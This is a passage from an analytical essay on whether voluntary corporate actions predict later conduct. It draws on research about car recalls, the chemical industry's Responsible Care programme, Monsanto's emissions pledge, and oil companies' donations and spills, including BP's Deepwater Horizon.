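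Kalaignanam and colleagues found that reliability improved mainly at brands the public already rated poorly. Highly rated brands showed no significant improvement, perhaps because a good reputation softened the criticism. Rhee, who analysed 1,853 recalls by 46 carmakers between 1975 and 1999, also found that poorly regarded firms did more to reduce their recalls, but found the same of well-regarded firms. Firms with middling reputations did least.

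Neither result shows that choosing to recall affects later failures, because both studies combined voluntary and involuntary recalls. Kalaignanam and colleagues' results suggest that large recalls, voluntary or not, lead some weak carmakers to improve.

The evidence from other industries is less convincing. Bapuji and colleagues studied 192 firms that recalled toys between 1997 and 2007, and report that experience with recalls was associated with fewer later recalls. But the sample included only firms with at least one recall. A firm with exactly one recall in those years must have had none afterwards, so it would appear to have learned even if it had changed nothing. Some firms plausibly did learn. After Mattel recalled toys with too much lead in their paint in 2007, for example, it began testing every batch of paint at three stages of production.

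Kalaignanam and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Thirumalai and Sinha as evidence that medical device manufacturers have fewer recalls as they gain experience with recalls. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of food companies, describes earlier findings on recall experience and later recalls, including those for cars and medical devices, as mixed.

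### Recalls under pressure

An observer can learn less about a firm from a recall if outside pressure prompted it. Astvansh and colleagues tested whether news coverage prompts voluntary recalls. For each carmaker, they compared the number of news reports about its vehicles' safety each month with the number of vehicles it voluntarily recalled the following month, relative to its sales.

An increase from one report to nine raised voluntary recalls by an estimated 75 percent of their average. Negative coverage drove the effect, which appeared only for serious defects. There was no significant effect on recalls that followed an NHTSA investigation.

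News coverage and recalls might rise together only because a car is dangerous. To account for this, the researchers used news about environmental, social and governance problems at similar carmakers. Such news tends to draw reporters to the whole group, but should not by itself cause any one company to recall its cars. This assumption could fail if the carmakers share a supplier whose faulty part causes both the bad news and the recalls. Using a second method that doesn't rely on this assumption, the researchers also found a positive effect. It was much smaller, about 14 percent of the average by the same calculation, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

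A manager who sees nine critical articles in a month has reason to expect that customers and regulators will soon learn of a fault. Such coverage raises the probability of detection, which was also the crucial number in the calculation about DuPont's incinerator. Recalling the cars can then be cheaper, even for a firm that cares only about profit. A recall that follows heavy coverage therefore deserves less credit than one like Volvo's, over a fault that apparently nobody outside the company had noticed.

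Research on China supports this reading. Geng and Shi (2024) find that carmakers there issue too few recalls. In their model, stronger regulation always makes a recall more likely, but the effect of market pressure depends on how likely buyers are to discover the defect.

Carmakers may also time their recalls to attract less attention. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business describes a study that found 73 percent of car recalls over 48 years came in clusters. A typical cluster lasted 34 days, with about eight recalls after the first. Some clustering would happen by chance, and some because companies buy parts from the same suppliers. But a firm that waits for a competitor to announce a recall first is probably considering its reputation as well as its customers' safety.

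A voluntary recall may show only that the repair was cheap or that the firm could afford it. *Who initiates recalls and who cares* (Rupp and Taylor, 2002) examined recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998 and found that manufacturers were more likely to start the inexpensive ones. The government tended to start larger recalls that involved less hazardous defects, older models and financially weak firms.

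It is also unclear whether a voluntary recall costs a firm anything overall. *Corporate Motivations of Product Recall Strategy* (2014) notes that share prices do no better after voluntary recalls than after involuntary ones. But MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a summary of research on 280 recalls, concludes that voluntary recalls are best for a company's value in the long run. If so, even a careless firm would have reason to recall products voluntarily, provided its shareholders were patient.

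### Does a recall change a firm or reveal it?

The difference in cost could explain some of Haunschild and Rhee's result. A prosperous carmaker can afford both to recall early and to build better cars, so it would have more voluntary recalls and fewer involuntary ones later even if it learned nothing from the voluntary ones. Kalaignanam and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences between firms as an explanation, but not changes within a firm during the period. For example, a new head of quality might order a large recall and redesign the factory in the same year, and the improvement would come from the redesign.

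If prosperous, careful firms recall early and also have fewer failures, an early recall can help an observer forecast a firm's failures even if the recall itself does nothing to reduce them. Studies that compare each firm with itself remove the lasting differences between firms, so they can show whether a recall changes a firm but not whether it is a sign of what the firm was already like.

Simple comparisons between firms suggest that recalls are a poor guide to reliability. In Kalaignanam and colleagues' data, the correlation between the size of a make's recalls and its reliability was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rhee lists 36 recalls by Volvo and 30 by Toyota between 1975 and 1999, although Toyota sold far more cars. This could mean that Volvo built worse cars, looked harder for faults, or had more trouble with American regulators.

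Researchers could separate these explanations by following one faulty part that a supplier had sold to several carmakers. The defect would be the same, so differences in how quickly the companies recalled it would more likely reflect differences between the companies. Researchers could then compare the companies' later injury rates on other models. To find out whether choosing to recall changes a firm, they would need a change in the regulator's activity that was unrelated to the firm, such as a budget cut or a new legal power. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) provides a record of NHTSA's defect investigations that could support such a study.

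Ford shows why the number of recalls is not enough to judge whether a company has become more careful. It issued 152 in 2025, according to FOX 9's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*, almost twice the previous record of 77, which General Motors set in 2014. Ford may have built worse cars or become better at finding old faults. In the invented example above, the careless maker's recalls rose from 19 to 34 when it improved its detection. Ford was also under pressure from NHTSA, which in November 2024 had penalised it for recalling cars with faulty rear-view cameras too slowly and required it to review its earlier recalls. Injury and reliability figures for Ford's cars over the next few years will be better evidence.

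## Did chemical firms that promised more than the law required do better?

Recall counts are hard to interpret because they depend on both how many faults a company makes and how many it finds. The American chemical industry is a better test. From 1988, some of its companies promised to do more than the law required on safety and pollution. Both these companies and those that made no such promise had to report their toxic emissions and most serious accidents to the government.

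### What members promised

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that it adopted in 1988 and made a condition of membership the next year.

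Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, covering subjects such as pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and distributors' handling of chemicals. These practices specified procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no numerical target. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

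Each member graded its own progress once a year. At first there was no deadline for putting the code into practice, and only a hired consultant saw individual companies' grades (Nash, *Industry Codes of Practice*, 2002). In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999. By then members could request a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, and about half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association says it has never expelled a member.

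The association's leaders knew that this looked weak. Members had agreed that each company would improve every year at its own pace, and the minutes of the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Executive Committee Meeting* (1992) record a long discussion about how to measure progress credibly without changing those terms. The points raised included "discomfort with third party audits". Several people from DuPont, which was then releasing PFOA in West Virginia, attended the meeting.

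According to the budget attached to the minutes, a member company with $1 billion in chemical sales would have paid $277,000 in ordinary dues and $131,000 towards publicising Responsible Care, together about 0.04 percent of its sales. The association planned to spend $10 million on that publicity in 1992–93. It budgeted about a tenth as much for the programme itself, although other departments also worked on pollution and plant safety.

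Careful and careless companies of equal size paid the same dues. Following the code cost more than the dues, but a careless member could do less of it. Joining was therefore cheaper for careless companies, when it would have had to be more expensive for them to signal which companies were careful. Both kinds of company could use the association's lobbyists and display the Responsible Care name.

One of the easier promises members made was to answer the public's questions. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested whether they kept it by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about their policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and that only 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing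 and able to provide the information.

Some members did take the code seriously. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 medium-sized companies, all of which had begun auditing the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals. Their overall efforts ranged from merely writing down what they already did to having senior managers put substantial resources into the programme. An outsider could not tell from membership alone where a company fell in that range.

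### Who joined, and what happened to their emissions

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of those companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of plants' emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the smallest spill of each that companies must report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

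Large companies, well-known companies and those that made little besides chemicals were more likely to be members in 1990, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies in the dirtier branches of the industry and companies that polluted more than their size and products would predict were also more likely to be members. This fits adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest parties to be the most eager to join a scheme or buy protection. King and Lenox found no sign that it was getting worse, since the companies that joined or left after 1990 resembled the existing members.

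Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members' pace stayed about the same. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that membership had no benefit. When King and Lenox compared each company or plant with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier in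 1990 than they were.

### Allowing for who chose to join

A company might join Responsible Care because it expects to have trouble cutting its pollution, or because it has already decided to do so. The programme would look useless in the first case and effective in the second, even if it changed nothing. Researchers can deal with this by using an instrument, something that makes a plant's owner more likely to join but has no other effect on that plant's pollution.

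Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*) used two sets of instruments on data from 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. One set relies on the fact that whole companies join Responsible Care, while pollution comes from individual plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, keeping Responsible Care's promises will cost Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. That makes Dow more likely to join, and if it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

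The other set can also be used for companies with a single plant. It includes whether the owner already belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in the plant's branch of the industry. A company that was already a member had joined for the lobbying and other services, and it acquired the new obligations when the association made them a condition of membership.

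With these corrections, members' plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled out three to four years of those reductions. A member that felt safer from regulators and campaigners might well have put less effort into cutting emissions.

The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and focused on air pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with estimates ranging from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The instruments also depend on an assumption that could be wrong. If Dow's managers learned something in New Jersey that they used in Louisiana, or ran all their plants in the same careless way, conditions at one plant would be connected with pollution at another. Statistical checks in the draft found no such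 problem but cannot rule it out. Neither version found that membership noticeably reduced emissions, but it is less clear whether membership increased them.

None of this research covers chemicals that were missing from the register, such as PFOA, so a company could have released any amount of them without affecting these results.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, also studied accidents, which the programme seems to have reduced. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, cover 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. The economists counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Employers must report such accidents to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency.

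Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members owned larger and more hazardous plants, and may have joined because of risks missing from the data. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions that the law already required it to control tightly. A company with a high share had less extra work under the pollution code, so it was more likely to join. Controlling those emissions means burning or absorbing gases before they leave the plant, which does little to prevent falls or explosions.

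By this estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. The reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 86 percent, for accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions, high pressure or violations of safety rules related to the code. The effect on fatal accidents alone was not statistically significant.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All accidents | Process and code-related accidents |
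|---|---|---|
| Recorded at non-members' plants | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Recorded at members' plants | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Predicted for members' plants without the programme | 4.31 | 6.70 |
| Predicted for members' plants with the programme | 1.32 | 0.95 |

The predictions cannot all be right, because the model predicts 6.70 process and code-related accidents but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, including those. The estimates are also imprecise, being statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. This smaller figure is easier to believe given how rare these accidents were. A reduction of that size would still have avoided about $180 million in damage a year.

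The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents at members' plants. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies had caught up.

### Why accidents and not emissions?

A chemical company bears much of the cost of its own accidents, because an explosion can stop production, destroy equipment and lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, and many of the listed chemicals were unregulated, so a company saved little money by releasing less of them.

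Accidents also cost less to prevent than emissions. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, a company can make its plants safer by getting senior managers to pay attention, and workers will cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Responsible Care was well suited to getting managers' attention. Chief executives had to sign their companies' reports, plants had to inspect themselves, and executives from leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. But cutting emissions usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and peer pressure does not provide the money for either.

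Accidents are also easier to see than harm from emissions. When a plant blows up, people know about it and know who owns the plant. Neighbours could use the emissions register to find out how many pounds of each chemical a plant had released, but not whether the chemicals had made anyone ill. DuPont had likewise protected its workers from PFOA better than it protected its neighbours.

Companies had another reason to watch one another's safety, because an accident at one could harm the others. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King found that this harm increased after a major chemical industry crisis and decreased after the industry created Responsible Care. The programme therefore protected members' reputations whether or not it cut pollution, though some of that protection was deserved if it did reduce accidents.

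The two results could differ partly because the studies used different instruments, and the accident estimates are too rough for a precise comparison. But the explanation could hold even if the effect on accidents was small, because it requires only that companies put more effort into the promise that also served their own interests.

### What outside auditors changed

In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require independent audits. The audits began in earnest in 2005. Every member had to obtain a certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

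Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants, to remove the effect of industry-wide changes. Certification made no detectable difference to emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

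The audits may still have helped a little, because a small improvement could go undetected in these results, particularly in something as rare as a serious accident. But there is good reason to expect little from them. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking progress, and a company can run such a system well while setting easy goals.

By the time the auditors arrived, the law also required non-members to do most of what members had volunteered to do. A 2013 draft by the economists Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado cites an estimate that government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002.

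The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,000 audits since 2004 and a 26 percent fall since 2017 in the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses among members' employees. It gives no figures for similar companies outside the programme, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall is due to Responsible Care.

A voluntary scheme can enforce its rules more strictly if somebody powerful wants it to. Nash reports that the chemical distributors' association ended the membership of nine companies that refused on-site audits. Distributors accepted the audit requirement because the manufacturers who supplied them were already insisting on inspections and could switch to other distributors. King and Lenox report that the nuclear industry's own safety institute twice passed its assessments of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered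 a shutdown in one of those cases. A company that intends to be careless takes a real risk by joining a scheme with consequences like these, so membership is better evidence that a company intends to be careful.

### Promises made to the regulator

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to join its own voluntary programme, 33/50, and cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by the end of 1992 and 50 percent by the end of 1995. This promise was much clearer than Responsible Care's because it specified the chemicals, amounts and dates.

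The clear target made it easy to check whether emissions had fallen enough, but not whether the programme had caused the fall. Cuts made between 1988 and 1991 counted towards the goal, although no company had yet joined, and emissions were also falling at companies that never took part. Researchers who allow for such trends in different ways reach opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues' draft lists four studies that credit 33/50 with reducing pollution, but it also cites contrary findings. Gamper-Rabindran found that participants in several key industries did not reduce their emissions when these were weighted by danger to health. Vidovic and Khanna, who also co-wrote the draft, concluded in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011) that 33/50, which offered participants no specific reward, was ineffective.

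Companies can also choose to report their own violations. Under a policy dating from 1995, the EPA reduces or waives part of the penalty if a company finds a violation itself, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that reported their own violations later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, even though regulators directed less enforcement at them.

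This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary action can predict later conduct. Environmental performance improved along with compliance records, which is more convincing than better compliance records alone, since inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations. Confessing a violation may also be harder for a careless company to copy than joining Responsible Care, because it gives the regulator a specific fact to check and commits the company to a repair. A company hiding worse violations also has more to fear from the regulator's attention.

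Reduced penalties make self-reporting a somewhat weaker signal. A company that expects an inspection may report a violation because the penalty is lower than if it were caught, much as companies sent in late reports on chemical risks when the EPA cut the penalties in 1991. Companies also choose what to disclose, so one could admit to a paperwork error without mentioning that it had put poison in a river.

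### Monsanto's 90 percent

In 1988 the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions worldwide by 90 percent from 1987 levels by the end of 1992. American companies had just been required to publish their emissions for the first time. The journalist Cristine Russell reported that Monsanto's three plants around St. Louis had released 4.4 million pounds of hazardous chemicals into the air in one year.

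No law required the cut. Holmes (1991) notes that Monsanto already met federal standards, and quotes a company representative who explained the policy by citing public trust and the company's "license to operate". The promise was unusually firm, with a number, a baseline and a date, and breaking it would have embarrassed the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Environmentalists List Top Polluters* reports that Citizen Action, a campaign group that published lists of the worst polluters, named Monsanto among the companies taking "real actions to reduce toxic pollution".

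Monsanto said in a later question-and-answer document that it had met the worldwide goal, but that its American emissions had fallen by only 81 percent. Both figures can be true only if its American plants produced no more than about 53 percent of its emissions in 1987. At 53 percent, its plants abroad would have had to stop emitting altogether, though a lower American share would have required a smaller cut abroad. Outsiders could check the American result against the public register, but the register did not cover the foreign plants that made up the difference. An 81 percent cut in five years was still far better than the industry's record of halving emissions in about a decade.

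The net cost is harder to judge. Monsanto's document gives staying ahead of future regulations as one reason for such investments, and in 1990 Congress did tell the EPA to set tight standards for hazardous air pollutants. Congress also offered a six-year extension to existing plants that had cut those emissions by 90 percent before the EPA proposed a standard for them. Monsanto could not have counted on this extension in 1988, but it shows how a company could recover some of the cost of cutting emissions early.

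The pledge was a poor guide to Monsanto's conduct over PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls), toxic and long-lasting oils used in electrical equipment. Monsanto was their main American manufacturer for four decades and made them at Anniston, Alabama, until the early 1970s. In 2002 Michael Grunwald reported in the Washington Post, from internal documents, that company managers told nobody when they learned in 1966 that fish placed in a local creek died within seconds. Most residents did not learn how contaminated their town was until the 1990s, several years after the pledge. In 2003 Monsanto and related companies agreed to a settlement worth about $700 million with more than 20,000 residents.

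Monsanto had also taken some voluntary steps over PCBs. In the early 1970s it restricted sales to sealed electrical equipment, and it stopped production in 1977, two years before a federal ban took full effect. But by then scientists had been finding PCBs in wildlife for a decade, so the hazard was public. The company did not disclose the contamination in Anniston, which the public didn't know about.

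Monsanto could keep its air pledge in full without disclosing what its Anniston plant had left in the soil and creeks decades earlier, because the emissions register recorded only what a plant released each year.

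## Can good deeds go with more harm later?

Responsible Care tended to attract the dirtier chemical companies, so a good deed might be a warning sign. This seems to be true at least in the American oil industry, where companies that donated more to charity later spilled more oil.

### Why a generous firm might be a dangerous one

Good deeds earn a company goodwill, which can soften the penalty when something goes wrong. Economists call this reputation insurance. It is most valuable to companies that expect something to go wrong.

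Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious spill would cost an oil company $40 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and that donating $1 million a year would earn enough goodwill to cut that loss to $30 million. If the company has a 5 percent chance of a spill each year, the goodwill is worth only $0.5 million a year on average, so donating loses money. If the company has corroded pipes and a 20 percent chance of a spill, the goodwill is worth $2 million a year, so donating is profitable. This is adverse selection, because the companies that choose to donate are the ones with corroded pipes, even though the donations cause no spills. It reverses Spence's separating condition, since the action is profitable only for the careless firm.

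Goodwill can also make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose the company with corroded pipes could reduce its risk from 20 percent to 5 percent by spending $5.5 million a year on repairs.

| $ million a year | Donation | Repairs | Average loss from spills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Repairs only | 0 | 5.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Donation only | 1 | 0 | 6 | **7** |
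| Both | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

Repairing the pipes would be the company's cheapest choice if it could not buy goodwill, but when it can, donating and leaving the pipes unrepaired costs less.

Psychologists have a third explanation, moral licensing, in which people who have done good feel freer to do wrong. A manager who is proud of the company's charity might worry less about a rusty valve. This could happen without any calculation, and even if outsiders would be no more forgiving.

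An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving money to randomly chosen oil companies to donate in their own names. Under adverse selection, these companies would spill no more than others, because donating would be unrelated to the condition of their pipes. Under moral hazard, they would spill more, but only if the public heard about the gifts. Under moral licensing, they would spill more even if the gifts were secret, provided the managers felt they deserved the credit. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the company could have prevented the harm and who knew about its good deeds.

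### Oil companies that gave more and spilled more

*Winning us with trifles* (Luo, Kaul and Seo, 2018) examines donations and spills in the American petroleum industry. The industry suits this kind of research because companies must report their spills under federal law and their foundations' giving to the tax authorities (Carlson School of Management, *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*).

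Luo and colleagues started with a model of a market containing clean and dirty firms. They examined how the outcome changes with how active and well informed the public is, how altruistic the firms are, and how much control they have over accidents. These conditions matter because the public has no reason to forgive donors if it knows only dirty firms donate. Forgiveness makes more sense if some firms give out of altruism and outsiders cannot tell which.

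The data showed that donations worked somewhat like insurance, since investors reacted less harshly to a spill if the company had been generous. The ESSEC Philanthropy Chair's *Using philanthropy as insurance* adds that generous companies were less likely to face lawsuits, and that the protection was stronger for accidents caused by the company's negligence.

The companies that donated more also had more spills afterwards. For every $100,000 a company donated, spills the following year did between $160,000 and $1.9 million of damage, according to the Carlson School. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, so the size of the link is much less certain than its direction.

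The estimate does not prove that donating $100,000 causes any damage, because a company that expands its drilling, for example, may have both more profit to give away and more wells that can leak. Luo and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the link was concentrated in spills that companies could control. An expanding company should also have more of the spills it could not have prevented.

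The link was also stronger in states with what the researchers call low civic capacity, where companies face weaker scrutiny. The Carlson School describes the link as stronger in Republican-leaning states, which tend to be friendlier to business. This pattern fits reputation insurance fairly well, since an alert public would be harder to win over with donations. It is weaker evidence against moral licensing, because any careless manager can get away with more where scrutiny is weak.

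Adverse selection and moral hazard both predict more preventable spills at generous companies, and Luo and colleagues do not claim to have distinguished between the two explanations. Adverse selection requires a company to have some idea of its own risk in advance. That is plausible for a company that inspects its own pipelines, and Gao, Xie and colleagues note that manufacturers often anticipate a product recall months or years before announcing it.

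A large donation is a bad sign under either mechanism, so an outsider trying to predict spills doesn't need to know which one is at work. But the mechanism matters a great deal to anyone thinking of discouraging donations, because if the cause is adverse selection, the pipes would leak just as much without the donations.

### BP's green decade

From 2000 to 2008, BP presented itself as the oil company that cared about the environment, running an advertising campaign with the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" and adopting a green and yellow sun as its logo. It also advertised a $4 billion push into alternative energy, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by the advertising blog AdPulp. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) reports that in a 2008 survey, a third of respondents thought BP was a green brand, and it ranked as the greenest of the major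 oil companies.

In 2005, halfway through the campaign, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 170. The next year a corroded BP pipeline in Alaska leaked about 200,000 gallons of crude oil. A commentator quoted by the advocacy group Oil Change International suggested "Beyond Pathetic" as a better slogan, citing both accidents.

According to Nealon's *License to Ill* (2013), Tony Hayward, who became BP's chief executive in 2007, ran safety training and said in 2008 that the company's safety record was among the best in the industry. In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven people and released about 206 million gallons of oil. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that many of their riskier decisions had saved time and money.

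Barrage and colleagues tested whether the earlier advertising protected BP's petrol stations. They compared prices at BP stations with prices at stations in areas that had no BP outlet, covering 5,526 stations in all. In the month after the spill, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, up to 18 percent of a typical station's margin. Over the five months before officials declared the well dead, the average fall was 1.1 cents, and sales to drivers using company fuel cards fell by 4.2 percent.

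BP stations' prices fell less in areas that had seen more of the campaign. BP might have advertised most where people already liked it, so the researchers used elections to correct for this. Political advertising crowds out other kinds, and the law sets election dates, so cities that held more elections for mayor, governor and senator between 2000 and 2008 saw less of BP's campaign for reasons unrelated to the company. By this method, an extra $3.6 million of advertising in an area offset 1.44 cents of the price fall, which was about the average fall at BP stations.

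The effect on the volume of business is less clear. Barrage and colleagues found no sign that advertising protected fuel-card sales. BP's share of petrol stations fell by about 6 percent in areas with less advertising, with no detectable fall in the others. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, because BP and its rivals may have marketed themselves differently after the spill.

The protection seems to have been greatest in areas with more hybrid cars and more support for environmental groups, where customers had the most reason to feel deceived. Barrage and colleagues suggest that the campaign persuaded people to blame the spill on bad luck.

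This evidence doesn't show that BP drilled less carefully because it expected goodwill to protect it. A cent or two on a gallon of petrol was trivial beside the $4 billion BP agreed to pay to settle the criminal case alone, so a company concerned only with money would still have wanted to avoid a blowout. Goodwill may be worth more when it influences officials. In *Crime, Punishment, and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong and Liskovich found that American prosecutors fined companies with better social records about $2 million less for bribing foreign officials, although those companies' bribes were no different and they cooperated no more than others.

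### Doing good to make up for harm

Companies may also do good because they have already done harm. *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility* (Kotchen and Moon, 2011) examined nearly 3,000 American companies from 1991 to 2005. It used yes-or-no judgements by the ratings firm KLD on about 80 items, and counted each company's strengths, such as charitable giving, separately from its faults, such as tax disputes.

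When a company's faults rose by one standard deviation, its strengths rose by about 0.10 standard deviations the next year. This estimate compares each company with itself over time, and estimates that also used differences between companies were larger, at 0.15 to 0.19. The pattern was stronger in industries under close public scrutiny, including chemicals, pharmaceuticals and cars. Companies criticised for how they were run tended to do more good in other areas while changing little about their management.

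The effect is small, but it makes the oil result harder to interpret. Suppose a company with bad pipes has a spill, donates to repair its image, and then has another spill because the pipes are still bad. The donation came before the second spill but didn't cause it, and the company may not have donated in anticipation of another spill. An observer who already knew about the first spill would learn little more from the donation about the risk of a second.

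In general, past harm may also be a better guide to a company's conduct than good deeds. Kotchen and Moon cite a 2009 study by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, who compared KLD's environmental ratings with companies' toxic emissions and legal violations. KLD's ratings of companies' faults summarised past performance well, but its ratings of their strengths did not predict performance.

### Do managers feel entitled to misbehave?

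Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong tested moral licensing at 49 companies from the 2002 Fortune 500 list, including IBM, Nike and Pepsi, all chosen because their chief executives had received a reasonable amount of press coverage. Companies that had done more good later did more harm, with roughly one harmful action for every five good ones, according to Nealon. The tendency was stronger when the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

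Forty-nine companies is a small sample, and the result has other possible explanations. A chief executive who cultivates a moral image may be deliberately protecting the company's reputation in case it later causes harm. Large companies in the public eye may also have more conduct on record, both good and bad.

*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* reports a similar pattern in a larger sample, with 7,412 observations according to its supplementary document. The researchers inferred a social target for each company from its own past and its peers. Companies that beat their target then did less good and more harm, while those that fell short improved. Much of this could be chance, because a company that has an unusually good year will probably look worse the next year even if its managers feel no differently. But the effect was weaker at companies with many short-term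 shareholders, who limit a chief executive's freedom to act on how they feel, and chance would not obviously produce that difference. The paper also reports experiments in which a better image of the firm raised managers' opinion of their own morality, which affected their decisions.

Experiments offer the cleanest evidence that licensing exists. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 workers and introduced a socially responsible programme for some of them. The programme led 20 percent more of the workers to shirk their main duty. Shirkers gained nothing from the public's goodwill, so reputation insurance cannot explain this. But the finding comes from routine tasks and may not apply to an engineer checking a pressure reading, since ignoring it could kill the engineer.

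Famous scandals are weaker evidence than they seem that good deeds go with more harm later. The review *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* describes how Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed, and how Volkswagen publicised its efforts to make its cars greener before its emissions scandal. People remember these cases because they ended badly, and such examples leave out generous companies that never had a scandal.

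### When a good name makes things worse

Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied recalls in the American car industry between 1975 and 1999 and found that the market punished carmakers with a reputation for quality more than it punished others. Buyers expected more of these companies, so a defect was a bigger disappointment. The penalty was smaller for specialists and for carmakers with few equally reputable rivals. Reputable carmakers therefore could not always count on goodwill to soften the penalty for harm, which would have given them less reason to be careful.

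Oil companies' donations may have protected them because donations are not evidence of the state of a company's pipelines, so a spill does not contradict the reputation they build. A recall, by contrast, directly contradicts a reputation for well-made cars. If this explanation is right, a reputation for safety pushes a firm to keep up its standards, as Volvo's brand did, while a reputation for charity leaves it somewhat freer to lapse.

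BP doesn't quite fit this, because it had advertised its concern for the environment and then caused an environmental disaster. But Barrage and colleagues compared areas with more and less BP advertising, whereas Rhee and Haunschild compared different companies. BP might therefore have lost more overall than an oil company that had never claimed to be green, while losing least where its advertisements had been most persuasive.

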